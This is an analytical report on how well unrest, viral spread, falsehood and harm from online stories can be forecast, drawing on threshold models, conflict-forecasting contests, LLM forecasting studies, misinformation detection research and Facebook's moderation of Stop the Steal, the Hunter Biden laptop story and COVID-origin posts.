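The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the classic explanation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 starts alone by breaking a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

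If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two others to act. A survey of grievances would find no meaningful difference between this crowd and the original one, yet only the original produces a riot of 100 people.

The example is deliberately fragile. In a crowd of 10,000, several people would probably have almost the same threshold, so one person's change of mind would rarely matter. But large crowds can have tipping points too. If thresholds are measured as percentages of the crowd and *r* is the percentage who have joined, joining stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, where *F*(*r*) is the percentage of people whose threshold is *r* or lower. At that point, everyone whose threshold has been reached has already joined. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an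 average of 25% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, joining stops at about 4% of the crowd. With a standard deviation of 12.5 points, it continues until nearly everyone has joined.

To distinguish those two crowds reliably, a pollster would need well over 1,000 people to say truthfully how many others would have to riot before they did, which most people have never considered. Small differences have small effects away from the tipping point, so the model doesn't imply that all unrest is unpredictable. It suggests that a forecaster may be able to identify places where a minor incident could have large consequences, but will struggle to predict which incident or when.

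Truthful answers are also hardest to get where they matter most. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), a study of the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, the economist Timur Kuran argued that people who dislike their government often hide it in public because dissent is dangerous. Each person weighs the danger of speaking out against the discomfort of pretending, and the danger falls as more people protest. A government can therefore look secure while millions privately want it gone. Once a few people protest without being crushed, others feel safe enough to join, which draws in still more. East Germans had not known their neighbours' private opinions, and in a survey Kuran cites, taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76% said that the revolution had completely surprised them.

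Concealment also distorts the historical record. After a successful revolt, people who had supported the old government have reasons to claim they always opposed it, so the warning signs seem more obvious afterwards than they were. A developer who trains a model on such accounts may overestimate how visible the anger was. Anonymous posts can reveal some hidden opinions, and EMBERS counted Tor users to try to use people's wish for secrecy as a signal, but neither method shows how many others must protest before each person will join.

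### Forecasting more of the same

Both theories imply that forecasting should become easier once people are in the streets, because the size of the crowd and the government's response are then visible. The model in *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* used data from an uprising already under way, so its success in predicting the next day's protests is not evidence that it could have predicted the week the uprising began.

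A fair test of a protest forecast compares it with a rule that expects recent events to continue. In Bolivia, Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti compared their news-based model with SARIMA, a standard statistical model that used only the record of past roadblocks. SARIMA had an AUC of 70% one day ahead and 61% seven days ahead, compared with 68% and 58% for the model with news. They still preferred their own model because its probabilities were more reliable. Without seasonal history, the news signals did no better than chance at most lead times. Since a road that is shut today will often be shut tomorrow, these scores combine the easy task of predicting that a blockade will continue with the hard task of predicting when one will start.

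Armed conflict has a longer forecasting record, and forecasts based on past events are hard to beat there too. Teams from 13 institutions entered a challenge run through VIEWS, PRIO's forecasting system, to predict deaths in state-based conflict between July 2024 and June 2025. According to PRIO, the organisers' own benchmark, Conflictology, was leading in February 2025 for both whole countries and small areas. It essentially treats a place's recent death tolls as the range to expect next.

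A team in Munich built one of Conflictology's closest rivals for small areas. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) report that their models beat benchmarks built from conflict history in almost every test on data for 2018 to 2023, though by tiny margins. They divided Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 squares, and in an average month fewer than 0.4% had any deaths. With so many zeros, even a considerably better model can improve the average score only slightly, as the team confirmed with simulated data. The models may therefore be more useful than the margins suggest. But they trailed Conflictology on events that had not yet happened when the forecasts were made, which is a reason for caution about the 2018 to 2023 result.

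Mittermaier and colleagues also explain that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will break out. Poverty and weak institutions change too slowly to indicate a particular month, and past violence is often the only detailed, fast-changing information available, so forecasts resemble a blurred map of last year's deaths. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only seven squares reached that level, so at most 37% of those predictions were right. This is a single map, chosen to introduce a rival model that predicted eight squares, and it doesn't show how common the problem is. A system that relies on past violence will be worst at predicting outbreaks in places that have been peaceful.

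### Do language models do better?

A language model could in principle combine history, politics and current news. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two models whether deaths from armed conflict in a country would rise more than 30% above their recent level over a 30-day period. The test had 660 cases from 22 countries, and deaths rose that much in 132 of them, a base rate of 20%. The percentages below combine Nemkova's results for three groups of countries.

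| Forecaster | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always predicts a rise | 20% | 100% |
| Predicts a rise if deaths have just risen by 30% | 29% | 33% |
| Regression on 11 recent measures of violence | 30% | 59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, given only country and dates | 24% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, given only country and dates | 25% | 52% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, also given recent event counts | 21% | 32% |
| GPT-4o, also given recent event counts | 16% | 18% |

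The simple regression did best overall, though it had richer data than the language models, including the number of deaths. The language models' predictions depended mostly on the type of country. Llama predicted a rise in all 210 cases from the countries with the least English-language news coverage per conflict event, while GPT-4o never predicted one in Belarus, Iran, Israel or Poland, so it missed the escalation in Israel in October 2023. Adding counts of recent events made both language models worse overall.

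*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) reports a related experiment that gave Llama much fuller evidence on 310 cases from five countries. With a single attempt, Llama caught 25 of 65 escalations, and about 22% of its alarms were right, barely above the 21% base rate. When it had to diagnose why it was uncertain and then follow a matching instruction, such as comparing conflicting sources, it caught 44. The share of alarms that were right rose only to about 26%, so most of the gain came from raising more alarms.

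These results show why a new model needs testing against a simple regression. They do not set a limit on what language models can do, because Llama-3.3 and GPT-4o date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) found a more promising use for language models, which is to supplement existing forecasts. On 4,974 questions about future events, the best of four language models had 25% more error than the forecasts already available from markets, crowds and statistical models. Yet combining those forecasts with the language models' answers reduced their error by about 3%, because the two sometimes erred in different directions. The corrections were larger where fewer people had traded or made forecasts. A small protest that nobody has bet on might be such a case, but only a small part of the questions came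 from ACLED's conflict data, and the study did not report results for protests separately.

### Will the protest turn violent?

Announcements help much less with this question. The incinerator group's posts might give a date and a meeting point, which a program like EMBERS could find. But the posts are unlikely to include a plan to break down the fence, and if forty members have such a plan, they have good reason to discuss it elsewhere.

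EMBERS predicted whether each protest would be violent, but a warning that was wrong only about this would still score 3.67 out of four. The published results give precision and recall for all protests together, but not for violent ones separately. The developers describe some successes, including correct warnings that student protests around the Venezuelan city of San Cristóbal would turn violent in early 2014. In another example, EMBERS warned of a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February that year. By then clashes had been going on for days, and three people had died on 12 February, so a forecaster who just expected the violence to continue would have given the same warning.

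The large conflict programmes do not fill this gap. ACLED's forecasts leave out riots, and the VIEWS contest counted only deaths in armed conflicts involving a state. A good score in either is no evidence that a system can identify the two or three marches, out of a hundred announced, where people will get hurt. Such violence is hard to forecast partly because it can depend on decisions nobody has made when the forecast is issued, such as whether the police try to clear a square.

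## How well can one tell which stories will spread and do harm?

Suppose a member of the incinerator group posts that ash from the chimney has poisoned the water at a primary school. A platform that flags the story as dangerous is predicting that many people will see it, that it is false, and that it will cause somebody harm. Any of these predictions can be right while the others are wrong. The story might reach the whole town and turn out to be true. Or it might be false and widely believed but lead only to a crowded council meeting.

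### Before anyone has shared it

Events usually happen only once, so nobody can check whether a hit song or a famous rumour would succeed again from the same start. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this for songs by running several copies of the same music market in parallel. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to play, rate and download. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest were each placed in one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with zero downloads and drew people at random from the same pool.

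The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. They measured a song's success by its share of the downloads in each world, and its unpredictability by how much that share differed between worlds. Two groups of 700 would differ a little by chance, so they also compared random halves of the group of independent listeners. The worlds differed more than the halves did. In the second run, participants saw the songs ranked by popularity, as many social networks rank posts, and success became more unequal and harder to predict. Songs that were popular among the independent listeners rarely did badly and unpopular ones rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. Better information about the songs or the listeners could not have removed this uncertainty, because the worlds did not differ in either.

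People have stronger reasons to pass on a rumour about poisoned water than to share a pop song. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets than in their experiment, where participants could not talk to one another.

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to predict how many retweets each of 852 million tweets would get, using only facts available before anyone retweeted it. The tweets were from February 2015 and linked to popular English-language sites. The team trained its models on the first three weeks of the month and tested them on the last. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in retweets that a model accounts for, which is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect one.

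Facts about the content, such as its topic and how well the same link had done before, gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the account, such as its number of followers, gave almost 0.2. Adding the account's past average number of retweets raised this to 0.42, or 0.48 on a smaller set of tweets with complete data. That average alone predicted nearly as well as all the facts combined.

So a platform that flags a story before it spreads is mostly judging the account that posted it. It would probably flag a local radio presenter's post about the poisoned water and ignore the same words from a parent with 80 followers. This is sensible on average, since most posts from small accounts don't spread, but it misses harmful stories that start with one.

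More data might improve these results, so Martin and colleagues also simulated a network in which the forecaster knew exactly who had started each item and how infectious it was. When every item was equally infectious, R² could reach 0.93 under settings that resembled Twitter. When infectiousness varied by just 15% between items, the limit fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew the exact value for each one. This is probably because a few items then spread very far, and chance has more influence on how far. Errors in estimating infectiousness lowered the limit further. These limits come from a simplified network, and R² is sensitive to a few enormous successes. A platform that only needs a shortlist of stories likely to become large might do better.

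### After it has begun to spread

Prediction gets much easier once people have started sharing. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) studied cascades, the chains of shares that start from one post, using 150,572 public Facebook photos, each reshared at least five times. The researchers used each photo's first five reshares to predict whether it would reach ten.

The model was tested on whether a cascade would double in size, because guessing is then right about half the time whatever the starting size. The sizes of cascades roughly follow a power law, under which the share of cascades that grow from size *k* to at least size *x* is about *k*/*x*, so about half of those that reach any given size go on to double. The model was right 79.5% of the time. It was right 78% of the time using only the speed of the first few reshares, and 55.8% using only the content of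 the photo and its caption. Accuracy also rose with size, so it was easier to predict whether a photo with 25 reshares would reach 50 than whether one with five would reach ten.

Doubling from five reshares to ten is far short of going viral. Only 11% of photos posted by pages, which belong to organizations or public figures such as companies and celebrities, reached 100 reshares, and only 2% of those posted by individual users did. The model was slightly under 70% accurate for individual users and over 80% accurate for pages. New movements often start with individuals, so the lower figure is probably more relevant.

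The same data included many cases in which different people had uploaded an identical photo, which allowed a version of the music experiment. Some copies spread much more than others, a difference the photo itself could not explain. Given the early reshares of ten cascades of the same photo, the model picked the one that would grow largest 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Social influence accounts for both results. When people copy one another, a few chance early shares that nobody can foresee can decide which version takes off. Once those shares happen, they bring in readers who bring in more readers, so the version that is ahead tends to stay ahead. *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents* (2011) describes this pattern more generally, saying that social influence makes outcomes harder to predict beforehand but can make them easier to predict very early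 on.

Martin and colleagues call this second kind of forecast "peeking". They object that it amounts to predicting that something will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today, which doesn't help someone designing a hit. Cheng and colleagues reply, in effect, that people who manage viral content watch many cascades and need to know which ones are about to grow. Cheng and colleagues' view seems right for a platform, provided that enough of the audience hasn't seen the story by the time the forecast becomes reliable.

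### Accuracy against lead time

Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty (2025), in *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit*, measured how quickly forecasts improve. They followed 46,578 memes posted in 25 Reddit communities between March and May 2025. They classed just under 5% as viral, based mainly on votes and comments relative to the size of the community. They trained a model on posts up to 15 May and tested it on later posts.

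| Time since posting | Precision averaged over all levels of recall | AUC | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 1 hour | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 2 hours | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 4 hours | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 7 hours | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Random guessing would score about 0.05 in the first numerical column. The F1 score combines precision and recall at one threshold, so 0.44 could mean that both were 44%, or that precision was 30% and recall about 80%. The AUC of 0.92 after half an hour looks much better than the other two measures because it doesn't depend on how rare viral posts are.

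Models that used only the meme's content, including those built on labels from Google's Gemini, did no better than 0.13 on the first measure. As on Twitter a decade earlier, content was little help in predicting how far something would spread. The most useful information at 30 minutes was about the author and the community, and by seven hours it was how quickly votes and comments were arriving.

Cheng and colleagues found that, among photos that eventually got at least 100 reshares, accuracy rose linearly with the number of reshares the model was given, so there was no natural point at which to stop waiting. Waiting longer improves the forecast but leaves fewer people to protect. This tradeoff affects any "circuit breaker", a proposed pause on the sharing of fast-growing posts while somebody checks them.

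The Reddit figures probably overstate the benefit of waiting. The model predicted a meme's final score, which includes the votes and comments it had already received, so part of the forecast made after seven hours was a count of past activity. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) defines the task more strictly, as predicting growth after the observation period ends. The Reddit researchers also excluded posts that moderators had removed, which are likely to include the ones a platform would most want to catch.

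Gupta, Gorle and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades*, used the stricter definition on 1,774 cascades of tweets about 295 claims. They observed each cascade for 30 minutes, predicted how much it would grow afterwards, and tested the model on claims left out of training. Predicting from the number of tweets so far gave an R² of 0.31. Adding measures of how the tweets had branched and when they arrived raised it to 0.32, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Among cascades that already had at least 15 tweets, these measures raised R² from 0.25 to 0.40, but there were only 97 such cascades, so this gain could also be due to chance.

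Early signals may be less informative for false stories than for true ones. *From Veracity to Diffusion* (2025) reports a test on a standard collection of real and fake news. For real news, the AUC for predicting which stories would end up in the top 5% rose from 0.69 after one tweet to 0.91 after ten. For fake news, it fell from 0.66 to 0.54, which is close to guessing. The fake news results were unstable, so they don't prove that false stories are unpredictable, but they are a reason to test the two kinds separately.

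Forecasts may also stop working when a platform changes how it ranks posts. *Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality* (2026) fits growth curves to posts on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It limits its estimates to those months because each revision of X's algorithm may change how posts spread. It also predicts only the shape of a post's growth, not which posts will go viral.

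### Is it false?

Published results make this look like the easiest of the three predictions. Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *[SoK] The Challenges of Machine Learning for Trust and Safety*, reviewed 248 papers on automated misinformation detection from 2009 to 2023. Of the papers that gave performance figures, about 70% reported an accuracy above 80% on at least one task, and some reported nearly perfect accuracy. Yet platforms still relied heavily on user reports and human moderators. Meta has used classifiers to look for hoaxes, but in October 2023 Twitter's former head of trust and safety said that no automated solution worked in all cases.

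The gap exists partly because very few of the systems check facts. Most detect something that tends to accompany falsehood, such as emotional language, a source with a poor reputation or an unusual pattern of sharing. A program that treats alarm as a sign of falsehood would flag the story about the school's water, but it would also flag an accurate warning from a frightened parent. Systems that rely on patterns of sharing often can't flag a story early, because the pattern appears only after the story has gone viral.

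The test data cause other errors. About half of the papers on short claims used two collections of fact-checked political statements, one of them a fixed set from 2017. 42% of the papers on news articles trained and tested a program on the same stories, such as the 2016 US election. A program can do well on such a test by learning which names and phrases appeared in that year's hoaxes, but this doesn't help it with a new subject. In one of the few tests in which writers tried to evade detection, accuracy fell from over 80% to about 50%.

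Xiao and Mayer showed how this happens by re-running a neural network published in 2021. It was 99.5% accurate on its original set of 45,000 articles, but all the true articles in that set came from Reuters. On 804 articles about the war in Syria, it was 52% accurate. They then tested it on 100 new articles from Reuters and 100 from the New York Times, all of them true, so every mistake meant calling a true article false. Accuracy was 73% for Reuters and 67% for the Times. Next they changed names, figures and verbs in half of the articles to make them untrue while keeping the style. Accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The network seems to have learned something about the style of articles but very little about whether they were true.

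Even the base rate of falsehood depends on who does the labelling. Xiao and Mayer cite a study of election news from 2016 in which the share of misinformation ranged from 2% to 40%, depending on which reference site the researchers used. A classifier with 80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate would have a precision of 73% if the share were 40%, but about 8% if it were 2%.

### Breaking news and newer language models

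The review left language models for later work. They have changed part of the problem, because a program that can read a claim, search for evidence and compare the two can at least attempt to check facts. Finding the evidence is feasible when it exists. Gupta and colleagues tested a fairly simple search program on 229 claims about COVID-19, using 347 scientific documents. It put a relevant document among its top five results for 74% of the claims and among its top 20 for 94%. It was worse at finding relevant sentences, placing one in its top 20 for only 58% of the claims.

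Those documents existed because scientists had already done the research. An hour after someone posts about the school's water, there may be no laboratory result for a program to find. The only evidence may be the post and people's reactions to it.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether replies to a rumour help show if it is true, using 563 Twitter threads from six breaking news events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, labelled the first 15 replies in each thread for emotion, agreement with the rumour and other features. The researchers then tested how well a statistical classifier could use these labels to separate true rumours from false ones in events left out of its training data. Its AUC was 0.54, where 0.50 is guessing. Adding the language model's judgements of whether each reply was factually accurate raised the AUC to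 0.56. Using the timing and arrangement of the replies, without any language model, also gave 0.54.

The same researchers selected the ten most informative features, then measured them on the threads they had used for the selection. True and false rumours looked clearly different there, but most of that difference evidently did not carry over to new events. The review found the same weakness in older systems.

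The experiment is weak evidence about the best language models of late 2026, which are far more capable and can search the web. Such a model might find that a photograph of brown tap water is five years old, or that the laboratory named in the post does not exist. That would help detect the many hoaxes that reuse old material. But the model could not find the result of a water test that nobody has done, and the correct answer would then be "unverified" rather than "false".

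Unverified stories are often true. Of the 563 rumours, 414 proved true and 149 false. If a platform had suppressed all of them while it waited for confirmation, it would have held back almost three true reports for each false one. All of these rumours attracted at least 15 replies and were later confirmed or refuted, so the ratio may be different for rumours in general.

### Will it do harm?

Most false stories harm nobody. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) presents a model for identifying the harmful ones, to help fact checkers decide which claims deserve their time. The model grew out of a study of 250 claims that fact checkers had found inaccurate or misleading. The study compared claims that had contributed to harm with similar ones that had not.

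The model counts only harm that others can verify, such as illness, violence, distorted public policy or damage to a business. Being misinformed or briefly upset is not enough. Earlier research must also show that claims of this type have contributed to this type of harm, and the facts of the present case must show that the conditions for that harm exist. The user checks for those conditions by answering three questions in order.

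1. *Would people who believed the claim be seriously wrong about what happened?* A report of an air crash that names the wrong type of plane leaves readers with a correct understanding of the main facts. A report that names the wrong winner of an election does not. If the error is trivial, the assessment stops here.
2. *Do enough people believe it to cause the harm in question?* The number depends on the harm. A boycott that hurts a large company needs thousands of believers, but a single man attacked the Washington pizza restaurant at the centre of the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory in 2016. The user looks at how far the claim has spread and how people have responded. If that is unclear, the user considers what makes claims credible, such as whether this one is plausible, fits a familiar story or comes from a trusted source. Some harms need no belief at all, as when a false headline tempts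 people to click on a link that installs a virus.
3. *Are the believers able and motivated to act on it?* They may be ready to act now, or may become so if they hear similar claims repeatedly. The model records these as separate findings.

For the story about the school, the answer to the first question would be yes if the water is clean. To answer the second, the user would have to choose a harm, since disrupting the school would take many parents keeping their children at home for a week, while assaulting a lorry driver at the incinerator would take only one or two people. The third question separates readers in the town, who could walk to the gate, from sympathisers 300 km away.

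This is more precise than a list of angry words, and it can identify claims that are unlikely to do harm as well as those that might. Cunliffe-Jones hopes it will discourage regulators from suppressing false claims that have no serious potential for harm. But the third question is very hard to answer when one person is enough to cause the harm. If 10,000 people believe that a named factory is poisoning children, one of them may well be willing and able to attack it, and the replies may not reveal who. A cautious user would conclude that almost any widely believed accusation could lead to violence.

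Fact checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried the model since 2024. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied the first trial and concluded that the process can help fact checkers concentrate on the most urgent claims. This is evidence that people can use the model and find it helpful, but it does not show how often claims rated dangerous, or claims rated harmless, go on to cause harm. Cunliffe-Jones's goals for 2026 include an independent comparison of the ratings with real outcomes and a check on whether different users apply the criteria consistently.

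Until someone makes that comparison, the model has no known precision or recall, and its ratings are not probabilities. These figures can't be calculated from the original 250 claims, because fact checkers had already selected them from a far larger number, and knowing which ones ended badly makes it easier to find differences that seem to explain why. The model also covers only misinformation, but true stories can start riots too.

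These gaps matter less for the model's intended use. If a fact checker spends an afternoon on a claim that would have done no harm, the public still gets an accurate article. A platform that used the same rating to remove posts would need much stronger evidence.

### Multiplying the three probabilities

The chance that a story will spread, be false and do harm is a product:

P(spreads) × P(false, if it spreads) × P(harm, if it spreads and is false)

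The second and third terms are conditional, and it is easy to use overall averages by mistake. Suppose a platform flags 1,000 stories half an hour after they appear, and 440 of them eventually spread widely. That matches the Reddit model if its precision at 30 minutes was 44%. The other figures are invented. Of the 1,000 stories, 400 are false and 30 would lead to violence if nobody intervened. Multiplying these averages gives 0.44 × 0.40 × 0.03, which is about 0.5%, or about five stories.

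But the three properties are not independent. Suppose that false stories spread somewhat more easily, so that half of the 440 are false, and that violence is concentrated among widely seen false stories, following 10% of them. The correct product is then 0.44 × 0.50 × 0.10, or 2.2%. That is 22 stories, more than four times the first answer. The other eight violent cases come from stories that were true or that few people saw, so even a perfect system aimed at viral falsehoods would miss them.

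The chance that a story will both spread and do harm can also be lower than it would be if the two were independent. In the news collection used in *From Veracity to Diffusion*, the cutoff score for the top 5% of stories was about 20 times higher for real news than for fake news. If true stories spread further, false stories would make up a smaller share of the stories that spread than of all stories.

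The errors in the forecasts of spread, falsehood and harm can also be correlated. If angry replies raise all three estimates, a harmless story that makes people angry will score highly on each. The operator may then believe that three separate checks agree, when all three rely on the same evidence.

Better forecasts of spread and falsehood would prevent only some of the false alarms. If the platform could identify viral falsehoods without error, 10% of its alarms would precede violence, up from 2.2%. The remaining uncertainty is how often viral falsehoods are followed by violence, for which there is the least evidence. If the rate were 1% instead of 10%, 99 of every 100 alarms would be false even with perfect forecasts of spread and falsehood.

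## What happened when platforms and police acted early, or waited?

Platforms and police rarely publish how they responded to a warning. Most of the evidence comes from leaked documents, hostile political inquiries and companies defending themselves, and it mainly covers decisions that somebody later regretted or attacked. These cases show how little platforms and police knew when they had to decide, and how hard the outcome was to interpret afterwards, but they can't show how often early action works.

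### Facebook and Stop the Steal

On the night of the US presidential election in November 2020, Kylie Jane Kremer, an activist who supported Donald Trump, started a Facebook group called Stop the Steal, named after the false claim that Trump's opponents were stealing the election. The group gained more than 300,000 members in 24 hours, according to BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20*. Its comments contained so much hate speech and incitement to violence that the group quickly came up for review, and Facebook removed it two days later, on 5 November.

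Copies soon replaced it. According to a Facebook task force's internal report, which BuzzFeed News published in full, staff investigated whether the new groups were working together, but the early evidence was unclear. They also doubted that there was enough harm to justify designating the slogan itself, which would have made it easier to act against the groups as one movement. Facebook therefore judged each group and page separately, and removed one only when its own violations passed a threshold. Most of the posts and comments broke no rule individually. Staff recognised the groups as a single movement only after Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

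Facebook used AI classifiers to estimate how much hate speech, incitement and election denial each group contained. The results led to automatic demotions and to a queue for human reviewers. Reports of misinformation far exceeded what the reviewers and fact-checkers could handle.

In hindsight, the signals from Stop the Steal groups on Facebook look strong. Nearly 43% of them contained at least five items that Facebook classed as violence and incitement, compared with 0.89% of all groups about civic matters. At their peak, they made up almost all of the fastest-growing groups on Facebook. Many of their members also belonged to militia groups or to groups linked to the Proud Boys, a far-right organisation that Facebook had banned.

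But the task force chose these signals after the riot, when it knew which movement to examine. Because 43% is about 48 times 0.89%, an alarm based on those five items would have flagged more ordinary civic groups than Stop the Steal groups if there were more than 48 times as many civic groups, as there almost certainly were. The items are also only a proxy for violence, since most people who write angry comments do not go on to attack a parliament.

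The invitations were the clearest sign of organisation. Of the people who joined, 67% did so through an invitation, and just 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of the invitations. In the largest group, 137 people had each invited more than 500 others. Of these, 88 ran other Stop the Steal groups, and 125 had probably disguised where they lived. Yet 82% of inviters had invited fewer than ten people, and staff acknowledged that a campaign for democracy or human rights might recruit in the same way.

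Stopping the heaviest inviters might have prevented about a fifth of all joins (30% of the 67% that came from invitations), if people accepted their invitations as often as anyone else's. The true effect could have been larger, because early members bring in later ones, or smaller, because somebody else might have invited the same people. Facebook did limit invitations to 100 per person per day, a rule it had introduced after groups opposed to COVID-19 quarantines grew rapidly, but one person could still invite 500 people in five days. It added a stricter hourly limit for some new groups, but staff found that the movement grew substantially anyway.

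On 8 January, BuzzFeed News still found 66 active Stop the Steal groups. Even if Facebook had acted against the whole network in November, the riot might still have happened. Kremer and her mother, Amy, also toured the country by bus, their organisation held the permit for the rally in Washington, and Trump personally called on supporters to march to the Capitol. The Kremers also used the removal of their group to recruit, telling crowds in December that Facebook had shut it down. An earlier ban on the slogan might have reduced the crowd, or it might have moved the organisers to other services with a stronger grievance. The task force wrote that the groups were not directly organising violence offline. It thought they had done harm by making hatred and rejection of the election result seem normal, which is much harder to connect to particular rioters' actions.

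Whether Facebook's response counts as a false negative depends on whether the case is the first group or the whole movement. Facebook identified the group as dangerous and removed it within two days, but it failed to identify the movement as dangerous.

### The Patriot Party

Some of Trump's supporters then wanted to form a new party, the Patriot Party. On 31 December, somebody posted an image with the words "OCCUPY CONGRESS" and the date 6 January in a private Patriot Party group with about 23,500 members. After the riot, Facebook's staff traced how the party's name was spreading among people who had used "Stop the Steal". When they removed a group, they temporarily restricted other groups that its members were joining in large numbers. They also restricted the people who posted and invited others most. The Patriot Party never grew as large as Stop the Steal, and the task force concluded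 that Facebook had stopped it "before it was able to spread".

The task force's own figures could mean that the restrictions worked, or that few people were interested in the Patriot Party. Only 1.1% of the members of Stop the Steal groups that Facebook had acted against joined a Patriot Party group that it also acted against. The two sets of groups had three administrators in common out of roughly 1,000. According to the same report, the new party's leaders had mixed success in recruiting, and the best-known figures in Stop the Steal did not want to be seen abandoning the Republicans. In February 2021, Trump publicly ruled out starting a new party. By then, hundreds of people were also facing arrest over the riot, which may have discouraged others from joining anything similar.

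Facebook staff had no comparable unrestricted movement to judge the restrictions against. Stop the Steal is a poor substitute because it began on election night with a sitting president promoting its central claim. The failure of one offshoot is also weak evidence that the restrictions worked. Suppose 90% of such offshoots fade without any interference, and effective restrictions would raise that to 95%. Seeing one offshoot fade would then be only slightly more likely if the restrictions worked than if they did nothing. Facebook would have had a far better test if it had left some randomly chosen groups unrestricted.

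The task force also recognised that its earlier removal of Stop the Steal groups may have helped the Patriot Party to grow, because the two movements were competing for supporters. Staff measured the spread of the party's name and groups, but they had no estimate of how much violence the restrictions prevented.

### The laptop story and the origin of COVID-19

Three weeks before the same election, Facebook acted early on a news story that it feared was Russian disinformation, which it turned out not to be. On 14 October 2020 the New York Post published emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, a son of the Democratic candidate, Joe Biden. The FBI had warned Facebook about a possible Russian disinformation operation concerning the Biden family and Burisma, a Ukrainian energy company. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later told Congress in a letter quoted by Fortune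 (2024) that the company had sent the story to fact-checkers and temporarily demoted it while waiting for their answer. These accounts describe Facebook's staff acting on the FBI's warning and do not describe any AI model predicting that the story was false.

*Election Interference* (2024), a report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority, gives the fullest account of what staff thought. It is openly hostile to the FBI but draws on Facebook's internal messages. According to a summary in National Review, employees first noticed that the story was exactly what the FBI had told them to expect, then realised that they lacked evidence for that explanation. Some companies asked the FBI for more information, but it refused to acknowledge that it already had the laptop and had authenticated it.

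The story's resemblance to the warning was weak evidence against it, because a genuine leak about Burisma would also have matched the warning. A specific warning makes staff alert to every story on the subject, whether true or false. Human reviewers could have corrected for this only if they had a fact that showed which kind of story this was, and the agency that had issued the warning was withholding that fact.

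The size of the error is uncertain. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* describes the demotion as lasting a few hours, but Zuckerberg recalled five or seven days in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan. He called the reduction in the story's audience meaningful but gave no figure. No one can tell from this whether the demotion changed any votes. The damage to Facebook's reputation is easier to see, since Republicans were still citing the case years later. In the letter, reprinted in *Meta boss expresses regret over bowing to state censorship pressure* (Bicheno, 2024), Zuckerberg accepted that the story was not Russian disinformation and that Facebook should not have demoted it.

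Facebook has since stopped demoting stories while fact-checkers assess them. This prevents a repeat of the laptop error, but it also lets every new hoax spread without demotion until fact-checkers have assessed it.

In February 2021, Facebook began removing posts that said the COVID-19 virus was man-made, after adding this to a list of claims it considered debunked. It stopped in May, citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin and advice from public health experts. People made both decisions, though Facebook generally used software to help find posts that repeated a banned claim.

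The claim remained unproven after the reversal. A summary of US intelligence assessments published that August showed agencies divided over whether the virus had first infected people through an animal or a laboratory accident. Most judged, with low confidence, that nobody had genetically engineered it. A virus can escape from a laboratory without being man-made, a distinction that many posts ignored. Facebook mistakenly treated an open question as settled, which hindered people trying to discuss it for more than three months.

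It is also unclear what harm the removals were meant to prevent. According to Meta's *Our approach to misinformation* (2025), the company removes false claims when they are likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, or when they could interfere with voting. A post telling people to drink bleach meets the first test. A post about the virus's origin might encourage attacks on people of Chinese descent, but only after several more steps, and the removals produced no evidence about how often those steps would have followed. In his letter, Zuckerberg admitted in general terms that Facebook had made some choices about COVID-19 posts that it would not make again "with the benefit of hindsight and new information" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024).

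### Switching off hoax demotion

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, decided that it was acting on too many alarms and announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. Platformer, citing sources and an internal document, reports that Meta also told the teams that rank posts there to stop penalising misinformation.

This system relied on an AI classifier that estimated how likely a fact-checker was to rate a post false. It used signals such as whether the page had often shared false news, whether commenters said they did not believe the post, and whether users had reported it. Meta used the estimates to choose posts for checking, and demoted those that fact-checkers rated false. The fact-checker's verdict was a proxy label that did not measure whether a post would harm anyone.

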